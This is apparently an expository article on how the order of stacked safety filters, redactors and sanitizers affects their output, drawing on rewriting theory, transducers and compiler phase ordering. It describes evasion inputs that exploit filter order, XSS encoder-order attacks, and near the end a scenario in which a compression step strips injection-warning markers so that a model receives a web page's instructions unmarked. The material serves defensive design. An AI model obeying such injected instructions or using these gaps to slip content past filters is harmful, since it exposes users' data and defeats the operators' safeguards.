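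Most redactors use regular expressions instead of fixed words, and a pattern for email addresses matches infinitely many strings. *Infinite regular Thue systems* covers such rules if they shorten the text and have finitely many different replacements. Confluence is undecidable for these rules in general, but decidable if each replacement is at most one symbol long. Redactors that replace text with labels meet that condition if each label counts as one symbol.

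However, as with the `aba` rule, the answer may not describe the actual filter. A rule that replaces any run of two or more digits with `#` is not confluent, because it can turn `1234` into either `#` or `##`. But a real redactor normally takes the longest match, which always produces `#`.

A system whose left-hand sides never overlap, even with copies of themselves, has no critical pairs to check. String systems of this kind are called *orthogonal*. (For rules with variables, the term also requires that no variable occur twice on a left-hand side.) Orthogonal systems are confluent whether or not they terminate, because two steps at separate places always lead to the same result after one more step each. For example, the rule that replaces `&` by `&amp;` never terminates, but it is confluent because its pattern is a single character and cannot partly overlap with itself.

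Automatic provers exist for sets of rules too large to check by hand. Gutiérrez, Lucas and Vítores (2024), in *Proving Confluence in the Confluence Framework with CONFident*, describe one called CONFident, which breaks a system into smaller problems and tries different techniques on each. Because the general problem is undecidable, CONFident may return "maybe" as well as "yes" or "no", and a time limit can end the search. An annual competition tests the provers on up to 100 problems per category, drawn from a database of 1,628. The prover CSI won the string rewriting category in 2026, ahead of CONFident, according to Confluence Competition's *CoCo 2026 Results* (2026).

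Provers sometimes give wrong answers. *15th Confluence Competition* (Middeldorp, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers exclude tools that give incorrect results, and that one prover was disqualified from a category in 2024. Some provers therefore also write out their proofs for CeTA, a checking program that its developers proved correct with a proof assistant. An engineer who relies on a "yes" to leave a stack unchanged should prefer one that CeTA has confirmed.

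### Finding every match before changing anything

Many redaction tools avoid the conflict between N and E by running all their detectors on the original text, so that no redactor works on another's output. They collect the *spans* that the detectors find (each with a start position, an end position and a data type), resolve any overlaps, and only then replace the text. Replacing from the end of the text backwards keeps the positions of the remaining spans correct.

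Presidio, Microsoft's toolkit for masking personal data, works on spans in this way. Each span also has a score for how confident the detector is. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* documents what happens when spans overlap, with the following examples:

| Overlap | Rule | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same characters | The higher score wins | `03-232323` as a phone number (0.7) and as a social security number (0.6) | `<PHONE_NUMBER>` |
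| One inside the other | The longer span wins, even with a lower score | `Inigo` as a first name, `Inigo Montoya` as a name | `<NAME>` |
| Partial overlap | The tool replaces both | `03-2323` as a phone number and `232323` as a social security number, within `03-232323` | `<PHONE_NUMBER><SSN>` |

The containment rule settles the conflict between N and E. In `john.smith@ex.org`, the name's span lies inside the address's span, so Presidio drops the name match and masks the whole address, regardless of which detector ran first or had the higher confidence score.

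For a partial overlap, Microsoft gives the sentence "I'm George Washington Square Park." Suppose one detector marks "George Washington" as a person and another marks "Washington Square Park" as a location. Counting from zero, the spans run from position 4 up to 21 and from 11 up to 33, so they share the word "Washington". The source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer API Reference* processes them as follows:

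1. It merges overlapping spans of the same type. These two have different types, so both remain.
2. It drops any span that lies inside another, or that covers the same characters as another with a higher score. Neither applies.
3. It replaces both spans, which gives "I'm `<PERSON><LOCATION>`."

Two redactors run in sequence would do worse. If the person redactor ran first, it would produce "I'm `<PERSON>` Square Park.", and the location redactor would find no match for "Washington Square Park". If the location redactor ran first, the result would be "I'm George `<LOCATION>`." These results correspond to `Xc` and `aY` in the example with letters. Presidio's output corresponds to `XY`, which neither order of the two rules can produce.

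An optional setting trims the shared characters from the span with the lower score. If the person has the higher score, the location span shrinks to " Square Park". The output with labels is the same, but it can differ if the developer replaces locations with a hash, because the hash is computed from shorter text.

Order can still affect the output when overlaps are resolved only once. If two spans cover the same characters with the same score, the choice between them is arbitrary, according to Microsoft. The code sorts spans only by position, so the label that appears may depend on the order in which the detectors reported the spans. Either label hides the data, so this affects the output's usefulness more than its safety.

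A more serious problem arises when a developer wants to keep one type of data. Presidio has a "keep" operation that leaves a span unmodified. Suppose a support chatbot needs email addresses to look up accounts, so its developer sets addresses to "keep" and names to "replace". Given `john.smith@ex.org`, Presidio resolves the overlap between the name and the address before it applies these settings. It selects the longer span, which is the address, and keeps all of it, so the name stays readable. The developer may have intended this, but no one could tell from the two settings alone that one overrides the other.

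Different tools can resolve the same overlap differently. Protegrity's *Handling Overlapping Conflicts*, which documents a tool for discovering sensitive data, attributes these conflicts to the classifiers' different detection strategies and gives the tool's own rules for resolving them. An engineer who replaces one redaction tool with another therefore has to retest overlapping cases, even if both tools detect the same types of data.

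### What critical pairs miss

Critical-pair analysis compares the rules' left-hand sides. It does not check whether one rule's replacement creates a new match for another rule. For example, deleting `<b>` from `se<b>cret` after the redactor has run leaves `secret` unredacted.

Completion can introduce this problem. The system N, E and C is confluent, but suppose each rule becomes a filter that runs once, in the order C, N, E. Given `john.smith@ex.org`, C has no label to match. N then produces `[N]@ex.org`, which E doesn't match because it is no longer a complete address, so the domain remains in the output. C repaired the conflict between the rules, but as a filter it helps only if it runs after N, which creates the label it matches. To find such cases, an engineer has to compare what each filter can produce with what the others match.

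Collecting spans on the original text can miss matches in a similar way. If a tool deletes a span instead of replacing it with a label, the characters on either side join and may form a pattern that wasn't in the text the detectors scanned. For example, deleting the name from `5105105Ann105105100` leaves a 16-digit number. Running the detectors again on the output would find it.

The other limitation is that some detectors have no fixed pattern to check for overlaps. Microsoft explains that Presidio's detectors may use rules, machine learning or both. A learned name detector has no left-hand side, and it may mark "Rose" as a name in one sentence but not in another. There is therefore no list of strings to compare with an email redactor's pattern, and no smallest overlapping text to test.

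Surrounding characters can also affect what such detectors find. Presidio, for example, can use nearby words as evidence that a number is a phone number. If an earlier redactor replaces one of those words, Presidio may miss the number, even though the two redactors are meant to replace different characters.

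## Can a program check whether two filters commute?

A program can find the conflicts that critical pairs miss by comparing whole filters. It builds one machine that applies A and then B, builds another that applies B and then A, and checks whether the two produce different outputs for any text. For many filters based on fixed patterns, this check takes seconds and covers every possible text, however long.

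Hooimeijer and colleagues applied this method to web sanitizers in 2011, designing a small programming language called BEK for writing them. Their tools translate a BEK program into a machine they can analyze and into ordinary JavaScript or C#. Barring bugs in the translation, the code that runs on a website behaves exactly like the code they analyzed.

### Filters as transducers

A *finite transducer* reads a text one character at a time. Its only memory is its current state, which is one of a fixed number of states. For each state and character, a transition gives the characters to output and the next state.

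One of the paper's examples puts a backslash before every quotation mark that doesn't already have one. It needs two states:

- In the normal state, it outputs a backslash and the mark when it reads a quotation mark. When it reads a backslash, it copies it and moves to the other state. It copies everything else.
- In the state just after a backslash, it copies the next character, whatever it is, and returns to normal.

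This turns `say "hi"` into `say \"hi\"`. A second application changes nothing, because each mark now follows a backslash, so the filter is idempotent.

An ordinary transducer needs a separate transition for every character, which is impractical for Unicode, where the class of "word characters" in regular expressions alone has 47,057 members. A *symbolic finite transducer* instead labels each transition with a formula, such as "c is neither a quotation mark nor a backslash", and computes the output from c. *Symbolic Finite State Transducers*, by Veanes, Hooimeijer and colleagues, describes a converter between two Unicode encodings that needs 16 such transitions, where an ordinary transducer would need 65,536. An *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula, determines whether any character can trigger a given transition.

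A check based on a regular expression also fits this model. It copies its input, and at the end it either accepts the copy or gives no output.

### Composition and equivalence

The program combines A and B into one machine whose states are pairs, one state from each. For each character, it runs B on A's output, starting from B's current state, and records what B produces. The solver removes transitions that no character could trigger.

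The earlier example of the `<` and `&` encoders is a simple case, since each has only one state:

| Character read | `<` encoder first | `&` encoder first |
|---|---|---|
| `<` | `&amp;lt;` | `&lt;` |
| `&` | `&amp;` | `&amp;` |
| any other | unchanged | unchanged |

The two columns differ in the top row, so the program can return the single character `<` as a counterexample.

Larger machines may produce the same output at different times. The algorithm of Veanes and colleagues therefore runs both machines on the same input and keeps track of the *leftover*, the part of the output that one has produced and the other hasn't yet. If one has written `se` and the other `secr`, the leftover is `cr`. The machines are not equivalent if any of the following happens:

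- They write different characters at the same position.
- The text can end while there is still a leftover.
- They return to the same pair of states with a different leftover.

The last condition works because both machines treat the rest of the text exactly as they did before, so the same remaining output can't make up for two different leftovers. The program therefore needs to record only one leftover for each pair of states, and the search ends because there are finitely many pairs. The program must also confirm that both machines accept the same texts, which matters when one of the filters is a check.

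In the worst case, the time grows with the square of the machine's size, but Hooimeijer and colleagues measured nearly linear growth on randomly generated sanitizers. When two machines differ, a separate search can find a shortest text for which they give different outputs. For the filters that delete `<b>` and replace `secret`, that text could be `s<b>ecret`.

Similar techniques can test whether a filter preserves an earlier guarantee, which is what safety requires. For the cleaner that deletes hyphens between digits, the program tests whether the deletion can turn text without sixteen digits in a row into text that has them. It works backwards from the forbidden outputs to the inputs that produce them, and keeps the inputs that the check would accept. It could return `5-105105105105100`, which passes the check because a hyphen separates the first digit from the other fifteen.

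### Two encoders on a web page

Two sanitizers in Google's CTemplate framework, JavaScriptEscape and HTMLEscape, do not commute. JavaScriptEscape makes text safe inside a JavaScript string, using codes such as `\u0022` for a quotation mark. HTMLEscape makes text safe inside HTML, using codes such as `&quot;`. Hooimeijer and colleagues report that certain attacks get through if JavaScriptEscape runs first, and that running HTMLEscape first stops them.

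Saxena, Molnar and Livshits explain the reason in *SCRIPTGARD* with a similar pair of encoders. Suppose a script adds a link to a page with `document.write('<a href="…">')`, where `…` is text from a user. An attacker enters a quotation mark followed by `onclick=` and some code.

If the JavaScript encoder runs first, it turns the quotation mark into `\u0022`, which the HTML encoder leaves unchanged. When the browser runs the script, it decodes `\u0022` back into a quotation mark and writes it into the page. The mark ends the link's address, so the browser treats `onclick=` as an instruction.

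If the HTML encoder runs first, it produces `&quot;`, which the JavaScript encoder then encodes. JavaScript decoding later restores `&quot;`, which the browser reads as an ordinary character within the address.

The browser decodes JavaScript before HTML in this example, so the website has to encode in the reverse order. In a link such as `<a href="javascript: onNav('…')">`, the browser decodes HTML first, so the JavaScript encoder should run first. A commutation test can show that the order matters, but it can't determine which order is right without information about where the text will go. Saxena and colleagues analyzed 53 large pages from real web applications and found 285 cases in which a series of sanitizers was wrong for its place in the page.

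### What the BEK experiments found

Internet Explorer 8 had a built-in defense against script injection. Hooimeijer and colleagues extracted 21 of its filters and translated 17 into BEK, spending several hours on each. The other four had to store a potentially unlimited number of characters, which BEK doesn't allow.

Seventeen filters form 136 pairs. For each pair, the team tested whether both filters would change any of the same texts. They found such texts for only one pair, and its two filters changed those texts in exactly the same way. The team concluded that the order of the filters did not matter, assuming that they had extracted the filters correctly and that the server did not modify the text.

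This is good evidence but not quite a proof. Suppose one filter changes only the text `a`, turning it into `b`, and another changes only the text `b`, turning it into `c`. They never change the same text, yet `a` becomes `c` in one order and `b` in the other. The paper does not report testing whether one browser filter could output text that another would change. Comparing the two composed machines for each pair would show whether the filters commute.

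The team did make that full comparison for seven implementations of HTMLEncode, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Four came from internal sources, and freelance programmers wrote the other three from an English description. The two implementations commuted in 12 of the 42 comparisons between different implementations (28.6%). Translating the code by hand took about three days, and all 42 comparisons then took less than a minute.

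The paper summarizes this as 28.6% of its sanitizers commuting. The 42 comparisons behind that figure count each of 21 pairs twice, so only six pairs commuted. All six are among four implementations that the team's equivalence test found to compute the same function, and any filter commutes with a copy of itself. No two implementations that behaved differently commuted. The figure therefore reflects how many of the seven implementations were equivalent, and is little evidence of how often sanitizers that do different jobs commute.

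All seven encode ampersands, which helps explain the failures. One of the freelancers' versions also encodes hyphens, which some others do not. If it writes a hyphen as `&#45;` and runs first, the next encoder changes that code to `&amp;#45;`. If it runs last, the code stays `&#45;`.

The paper's figure for idempotence, about 79.1%, also depends heavily on the sample. Of the 24 programs, 19 are idempotent, and 17 of those are the Internet Explorer filters. The sample does not include the seven versions of HTMLEncode, none of which is idempotent.

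Another experiment tested whether the HTMLEncode implementations could output known attack strings. All seven blocked every string meant for ordinary HTML, but only one blocked every string meant for an HTML attribute, such as a link's address. The four implementations that commute with each other were among the six that failed, so commuting did not make them safe in this setting.

### What later tools can do

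Veanes and colleagues proved that a program can always decide whether two symbolic transducers commute if each gives at most one output per text and the solver can handle their formulas. They also studied a more powerful machine with *registers*, which are variables that store characters. Registers help with decoding because turning `&#52;` into `4` requires storing the digits. For codes of up to six digits, a machine without registers needs more than 10,000 times as many states. However, no program can decide equivalence for all machines with registers.

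Current *string solvers* accept a wider range of filters. A string solver takes a list of conditions on unknown texts and finds texts that satisfy them or shows that none exist. An engineer could ask for a text x such that g(f(x)) and f(g(x)) differ. OSTRICH2 (Hague, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports user-defined transducers, replacement of all matches, and most features of JavaScript's regular expressions. It also selects among possible matches as JavaScript does. In `src='a' src='b'`, for example, the pattern `src='(.*)'` has one long match instead of two short ones. This avoids the problem with rewriting rules that allow matches the real filter would never make.

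OSTRICH2 is guaranteed to reach an answer for some large classes of conditions, but not for every condition. One of these classes, called straight-line, covers a series of filters followed by tests against regular expressions. Many preservation questions have this form, including the one about the hyphen cleaner.

An error in the analysis tool could still produce a false assurance. *Certified Symbolic Transducer with Applications in String Solving* (Kan, 2025) addresses this with symbolic transducers built in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The central operation computes every output a filter can give for a set of inputs, and Isabelle has checked the proof that it is correct. *The Equational Theory of Rational String-to-String Functions* (Bojańczyk, Lewandowski and Michno, 2026) gives a complete set of equations for the functions that finite transducers compute. If two such functions are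 equal, these equations are enough to prove it.

Commutation may also be a stricter requirement than an engineer needs. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) distinguishes between orders that produce the same text, orders that lead to the same final decision, and orders that lead to the same final decision whatever other components surround them. Suppose one redactor replaces card numbers with `[CARD]` and another replaces their digits with #. Their order changes the text, but a classifier that looks only for threats may reach the same decision either way. If someone later adds a message length limit, the decision may then depend on the order, because `[CARD]` is shorter than sixteen # signs.

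### Why the method stops at learned filters

Most current language models, and classifiers built on them, are *transformers*, a type of neural network. In principle, the method could apply to a transformer that accepts or rejects text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that for any simplified transformer whose numbers have fixed precision, there is a finite machine that accepts the same texts. But that machine can be impractically large. The paper proves that a fairly small transformer, whose size grows only polynomially with N, can count up to 2^(2^N). For N = 10, the equivalent finite machine can need a number of states comparable to 2^(2^10), which has 309 digits.

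They also prove that testing two such transformers for equivalence is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the test needs memory that grows exponentially with their size. Particular classifiers may be easier to analyze, but no one has a practical method for those in use. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how to convert text-generating transformers into weighted automata. The conversion needs a table whose size grows as V^(2θ), where V is the number of distinct tokens (units of text) the model handles and θ is a cutoff the user chooses. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, the table has about 6 × 10^18 entries. The paper did not test the method on real models.

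*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few studies that verify transformers, and those concern robustness, meaning whether a small change to the input can alter the result. Commutation with a redactor is a similar property, since the classifier must give the same verdict before and after redaction. But it must do so for every text the redactor changes, and replacing a full name and address may not be a small change.

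A language model that rewrites text is even harder to check, because the program would have to compare the model's rewritten texts as well as any verdict. In a mixed stack, an engineer can prove which pairs of pattern-based filters commute and use sampling to check pairs that include a learned filter.

### What sampling can show

To test two filters by sampling, an engineer runs the same texts through both orders and counts how often the results differ. Suppose 3,000 texts produce no disagreement. If the orders actually disagree on a share p of such texts, the probability of seeing none is

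(1 − p)^3000.

This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement. For n texts without a disagreement, the bound is roughly 3/n. A service that receives a million messages a day could therefore pass the test and still have up to 1,000 whose result depends on the order. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million texts.

For a check and a rewriter, sampling is more efficient if the engineer tests only texts that the rewriter changes. If a redactor changes 1% of messages, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 useful ones. If the engineer instead tests 3,000 messages that the redactor changes and finds no disagreement, that limits the disagreement rate to 0.1% of those messages, or 0.001% of all messages.

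The bound holds only for texts that come from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover an adversary who chooses inputs deliberately. Ordinary customers do not write `se<b>cret`, so even a very large sample of their messages may not contain it. An attacker needs only one such text and can send it repeatedly. When both filters are simple enough to analyze, the transducer method finds such a text however rare it is, so a sample of 3,000 messages is not an adequate replacement for that method.

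### Filters that vary from run to run

A filter built on a language model may give different outputs for the same text. Two such filters commute if, for every text, both orders produce each possible output with the same probability. A deterministic rewriter r and a check that accepts a text x with probability a(x) therefore commute exactly when a(x) = a(r(x)) for every x.

Comparing a single run of each order would be misleading, because a classifier that accepts a message 90% of the time gives different results on two independent runs 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the order stays the same. The engineer therefore has to run each order many times and compare the acceptance rates. By the standard formula, detecting a difference between 90% and 92% with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 3,200 runs of each order. Averaging over different messages can hide an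 effect of order, because a redactor may make the classifier stricter on some messages and more lenient on others.

When the output is text, the engineer can use a test designed to check whether a company is really serving the language model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples from two sources to determine whether they have the same distribution. Here the two sources would be the two orders of the filters. The test uses a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy*, which depends on how similar the sampled texts are to one another:

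average similarity within order 1 + average similarity within order 2 − 2 × average similarity between the orders.

If both orders produce the same distribution of texts, texts from different orders are as similar on average as texts from the same order, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the engineer can shuffle the texts between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a result at least as large.

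According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying language model outputs, this test needs only the output texts. Another test in the paper also needs a reference model's probability for each token, which a stack of several filters usually can't provide.

Exact methods work for some filters that can give different outputs for the same text. *Symbolic Transducers* (2011) shows that a program can decide equivalence if there is a fixed limit on how many different outputs any text can have. A redactor that picks one of three false names and uses it throughout a message meets this condition, but one that picks again for each name does not, because a message with n names can have up to 3^n outputs. The exact method compares only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are.

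A test of whole distributions can also miss a rare leak. If one order reveals a card number once in 1,000 runs, the two sets of outputs may look almost identical. A better test counts violations of the guarantee directly, separately for each order. If 3,000 independent runs produce no leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate for the sampled texts is again about 0.1%.

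## What can be learned from the order of compiler passes?

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and improves it along the way, using a series of *passes*. Each pass works on the output of the one before, like a filter in a stack. Finding the best order for these passes is called the *phase-ordering problem*, and researchers have worked on it for more than four decades. Some of their results carry over to safety filters. Others rely on the fact that a correct pass never changes what the program does, a property that filters lack.

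### How one pass affects another

Consider this program:

```
debug = 0
if debug != 0:
    print(x)
return x
```

*Constant propagation* replaces a variable with its value wherever the compiler can work that value out. *Dead-code elimination* removes code that can never run or whose result is never used.

If constant propagation runs first, the condition becomes `0 != 0`, which is always false. Dead-code elimination then removes the `print` line and the unused variable, leaving only `return x`. If dead-code elimination runs first, it finds a condition that depends on a variable and removes nothing. Constant propagation then makes the condition false, but no later pass removes the code that can no longer run. Both versions return the same result, but the second contains a useless test.

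Constant propagation *enables* dead-code elimination here by creating work for it. A pass can also *disable* another by removing its opportunity to act. Jantz's *Understanding Optimization Phase Interactions to Reduce the Phase Order Search Space* gives an example in which two passes disable each other. A program has two branches, and each computes an address and then loads a value from it. One pass can merge the two steps into a single instruction in each branch. The other can move the load, which is identical in both branches, to the point where they meet. If the merging pass runs first, the loads contain different addresses and are no longer identical, so they can't be moved and two instructions remain. If the moving pass runs first, the load is no longer next to the address computation, so the steps can't be merged and three instructions remain.

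Like compiler passes, filters can enable or disable one another. Deleting `<b>` from `se<b>cret` enables a later redactor to find `secret`, while masking the name in `john.smith@ex.org` prevents a later redactor from recognizing the email address.

### Why no program can always find the best order

Touati and Barthou (2006), in *On the Decidability of Phase Ordering Problem in Optimizing Compilation*, asked whether an algorithm can tell if some sequence of passes makes a program run in fewer than T clock cycles. They allowed passes to repeat, so a sequence can have any length. They proved that no algorithm can do this in general if the passes can turn one program into infinitely many versions. Loop unrolling, for example, can do so because a compiler can copy the loop's body any number of times.

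The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program g, whether g outputs "yes" for at least one whole number. Each version of the program being optimized is labeled with a pair of whole numbers (m, n). On a hypothetical machine, version (m, n) takes T − 1 cycles if g outputs "yes" for m within n steps, and T + 1 cycles otherwise. Some version therefore runs under the T-cycle limit exactly when g outputs "yes" for some number. An algorithm for phase ordering could then determine whether such a number exists for every g, which is impossible.

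Nobody would build such a machine, but Touati and Barthou allow it. Because a compiler's model of the hardware is always incomplete, they let the running time be any computable function of the program and its input.

The problem becomes decidable under either of two restrictions. The first is that each extra pass adds to the resources used in compiling and the total is limited, so only finitely many sequences are possible and an algorithm can try them all. The second is that the compiler goes through the parts of a program once and picks the best single transformation for each, so the number of trials is at most the number of transformations times the number of parts.

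A stack in which each filter runs once meets the first restriction, since five filters have only 120 orders. The difficulty is in judging each order, because an engineer needs to know what it does to every text an attacker might send, whereas Touati and Barthou judge an order of compiler passes by its running time on one given input.

### What happens when researchers try every order

Trying every order is practical for small pieces of code. In *In Search of Near-Optimal Optimization Phase Orderings*, Kulkarni, Whalley and colleagues studied 15 passes on 111 functions from six programs. Testing every sequence for an average function would have meant 15^12 sequences, or about 130 trillion. They avoided most of this work by dropping any pass that changed nothing and by merging sequences that led to the same code, even if the names of the registers (the processor's storage slots) differed. This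 left an average of about 25,000 distinct versions per function, and they completed the search for 109 of the 111 functions. Jantz later applied the same method to 246 functions and completed the search for 96% of them.

On average, a function had 183 versions that no pass could change further. In rewriting theory these would be normal forms, and a confluent system would have only one per function.

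The team estimated that the compiler's default order was on average 4.6% slower than the best order for each function, while the worst order was 47.6% slower. For one function in a bit-counting program, the default was 8.3% slower and the worst order 233% slower. The default, a fixed order chosen by experienced engineers, therefore did fairly well but was seldom the best.

Jantz made the search smaller by separating the passes that simplify jumps from the rest, because the two groups rarely interact. The best code from the smaller search was as fast as the best from the full search. An engineer can use the same idea for filters. Suppose a stack has two groups of three filters, and every filter in one group commutes with every filter in the other. All of the first group can then run before the second without changing the result. That leaves 6 × 6 = 36 orders to compare instead of 720.

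### Learned orders

Recent work trains a model to choose the order of passes for each program. *DAPO* (Ge, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this for high-level synthesis, which turns ordinary program code into a circuit design. The system represents the code as a graph and was trained on 90 designs to learn, by trial and error, which of 45 passes to apply next.

The team then compared it with the commercial tool Vitis HLS on six designs. The learned orders made the circuits 1.67 times as fast on average, or 2.36 times as fast when the designer had added instructions about which parts to run in parallel. These figures probably overstate the gain on a typical design, because the team chose designs that Vitis HLS was known to handle poorly. One circuit without such instructions still became slightly slower, going from 30,300 to 30,500 cycles.

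One of their examples shows where a gain can come from. A designer asks the tool to unroll a loop so that it processes four steps at a time, but the loop has 1,482 steps, which is not a multiple of four. The standard order adds extra logic to handle the remainder. The learned order gets an even division, which would be impossible if each pass ran only once. It runs the unrolling pass twice, and the passes in between split off two steps, leaving 1,480 for the second unrolling.

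The best order also depends on what the user wants to improve. In an example from *MileStone* (Sadr and Alidoost Nia, 2026), one sequence of passes produces a program that needs 1.2 seconds and 5 joules to run, and another produces one that needs 1.4 seconds and 2 joules. The slower program would be better for a battery-powered device. The paper's learned system searches for orders within an energy limit. It cut running time by up to 45% compared with other methods under the same limit.

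### Pass order in quantum compilers

Quantum computers make more errors as circuits get longer, so their compilers also use passes to shorten circuits. *Evaluating the Effect of the Order of Optimization Passes in Quantum Circuit Optimization* (To, Quetschlich and colleagues, 2026) tests all 120 pairs of 16 passes from the compiler Qiskit, running each pair in both orders. The tests used six kinds of circuit with 5 to 12 qubits, translated for five types of quantum hardware.

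Order affected the result for 12 of the 120 pairs of passes, sometimes greatly. For two passes that both simplify single-qubit operations, one order usually shortened the circuit, while the other made it longer than it had been with no optimization. The effect also depended on the type of hardware, and for some pairs the two orders gave very different results on one type but identical results on another.

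The team also tried to repair the worse order by running its first pass again at the end. This worked in most cases for 7 of the 12 pairs. For two of those, repeating the pass sometimes gave a better result than either original order. Repetition could also make a circuit worse.

They then tested sequences of up to five passes, including 524,160 sequences of five. Whenever order mattered in a longer sequence, that sequence contained at least one pair whose order had mattered on its own. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test filters in pairs. However, adding a third pass sometimes reversed the better order for a pair, so the pairwise results identified which passes interact but not how to order them.

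The evidence is also weaker for filters than for circuits. The study compared circuits by their number of operations and the length of their longest chain of operations, so it counted different circuits with the same numbers as equal. Comparing filtered texts by length could miss that only one of them contains a password. An adversary could also look for an input like `se<b>cr<i>et`, on which any two of the filters give the same result in either order but the order of the full stack still matters, whereas the benchmark circuits were not chosen to find such cases.

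The team derived a recommended order from these results and put it into Qiskit's full compilation process. The recommended order beat Qiskit's default in 15 cases and lost in 17, measured by the longest chain of operations.

### Merging analyses

One way to avoid choosing an order is to merge the passes. This helps most when each pass needs the other's result first. A summary of Clifford Click's thesis gives an example much like this one:

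```
x = 1
do:
    if x != 1:
        x = 2
while more_input()
return x
```

A person can see that x is always 1. Constant propagation alone can't establish this, because the line `x = 2` might have run in an earlier iteration of the loop. A pass that removes unreachable code can't remove that line unless x has already been shown to always be 1. Each pass needs the other's result first, so repeating them in any order changes nothing.

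A merged analysis starts by assuming that x is always 1 and that `x = 2` never runs, and then checks for a contradiction. If x is 1, the condition is false, so `x = 2` doesn't run and x is still 1 in the next round. The assumptions are consistent, so the compiler can delete the test and return 1.

Click and Keith Cooper published a general approach to such mergers in 1995. In his thesis, *Combining analyses, combining optimizations*, Click merged four analyses, including the two above, and gave an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the program. *Combining Optimizations, Combining Theories* explains that a merged analysis can do strictly better than repeating the separate passes. But each new combination takes work to merge, and Touati and Barthou point out that Click and Cooper did not extend their proof to arbitrary passes.

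Redaction tools that collect every match before replacing anything use a simple form of this idea. Each detector works on the original text, and a single step then resolves the conflicts.

### Equality saturation

*Equality saturation* avoids choosing an order by keeping every version of the program until the end. Suppose a compiler is simplifying (a × 2) / 2 in ordinary arithmetic. One rule replaces a × 2 with a << 1, which shifts the binary digits of a to the left and is often faster. Another rule turns (a × 2) / 2 into a × (2 / 2), which further rules reduce to a × 1 and then to a.

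If an ordinary compiler applies the shift rule first, it gets (a << 1) / 2. The second rule no longer matches because the multiplication is gone, so the compiler misses the simpler answer.

Equality saturation never deletes the old expression. It uses an *e-graph*, a data structure that puts equal expressions into the same group:

1. The shift rule adds a << 1 to the group that contains a × 2.
2. The multiplication is still there, so the second rule also applies and adds a × (2 / 2) to the group for the whole expression.
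3. The remaining rules add a × 1 and a to that group.
4. When no rule can add anything new, the compiler picks the version with the lowest cost, which is a.

The e-graph stores shared parts only once. If 20 independent places in a program each have two versions, the whole program has about a million versions, but the graph needs to store only 40 small pieces. Some sets of rules can still add new expressions forever, so engineers set a limit on time or size. If the compiler reaches the limit, the order in which it applied the rules can affect the result again.

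The method has a more basic problem for safety filters, because it assumes that all versions in a group are interchangeable. Suppose a redaction rule puts `5105105105105100` and `[CREDIT CARD NUMBER]` in the same group, and the final step picks the shortest text. It picks the card number, which has 16 characters, over the label, which has 20. A redactor replaces text because the two versions are not equally acceptable, and an e-graph cannot record that unless the engineer builds it into the cost function.

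### Where the comparison with filters fails

A correct compiler pass preserves the program's meaning, so the order of passes doesn't change what the program does, though a bad order wastes time, memory or energy. Safety filters change or reject text on purpose, so running them in a bad order can let through content that one of them was supposed to stop.

This difference limits how far an engineer can borrow the compiler researchers' methods. A compiler can try thousands of orders and keep the fastest result, because every candidate is correct. An engineer might similarly search for the filter order that lets the system answer the most customers. With the hyphen cleaner and the card-number check, the search would select the order that lets the complete card number through, because the other order refuses the message. The search would be safe only if the engineer first ruled out every order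 in which a later filter can break an earlier guarantee.

Average results are also less useful for judging filters than compilers. A default pass order that loses 4.6% in speed is good enough for most programs, but a filter order that does well on average can still fail because an attacker needs to get only one message through.

### When a pass removes a security measure

Compilers do have one well-known problem that closely resembles a safety gap. Consider a program that handles a password:

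```
read_password(buffer)
log_in(buffer)
fill(buffer, 0)
return
```

The third line overwrites the password with zeros so that an attacker who later gets access to the memory won't find it. But the program never reads the buffer after that line, which makes the write a *dead store*. A compiler pass called *dead-store elimination* deletes such writes to save time. The compiled program still logs the user in, but it leaves the password in memory.

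In a 2002 message to a security mailing list, *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work*, Michael Howard of Microsoft warned programmers about code that looked fine in the source but lost the step that cleared secrets from memory when it was compiled. He noted that most modern C and C++ compilers removed such steps as an optimization.

The compiler is still correct as Deng and Namjoshi (2016) define it, because the output program has the same input-output behavior as the original, and the contents of memory after the function returns are not part of that behavior. They conclude that a compiler can be correct but insecure. They also prove that for several other passes security does follow from correctness, so not every pass needs a separate security argument. Deng and Namjoshi (2018) describe the missing requirement, which is that the final program should be at least as secure against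 attack as the original. A similar requirement for stacked filters would be that a later filter preserve the guarantees of the earlier ones.

The problem still existed fifteen years after Howard's warning, although developers had long known about it and had devised workarounds. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues surveyed the techniques that open-source security projects use to stop compilers from deleting these writes in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (2017). They also combined existing techniques into a new function for clearing memory, which they released publicly.

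One common workaround is to mark the memory as `volatile`, which requires a C compiler to carry out every write. Another is to put the clearing code in a separate file. The compiler can't inspect that code when it processes the main program, so it has to keep the call. But some compilers optimize again after combining all the files, and that later pass can inspect the clearing code and delete the write. Whether the second workaround succeeds therefore depends on which passes run later and how much of the program they can inspect.

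A stack around a language model could fail in the same way. Suppose one component puts markers around text from a web page to warn the model not to follow instructions inside them. A later component shortens long prompts by deleting words that add little to the meaning. It might delete the markers, since the page's content reads the same without them, and the model would receive the attacker's instructions with no warning. Shortening the page's text before adding the markers would avoid this, just as a compiler could keep the password out of memory by inserting the clearing step after its last optimization.

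## How does a wrong order create a security gap?

When a compiler pass deletes the code that clears a password, a later step defeats an earlier one. Ordinary software has long had many security flaws of this kind. The nonprofit MITRE maintains the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), a public list of the kinds of error that lead to security flaws. The list turned 20 in 2026 and contained 956 weaknesses in October, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Four of its entries, all dating from July 2006, describe checks that run too early or removals that leave something unsafe behind.

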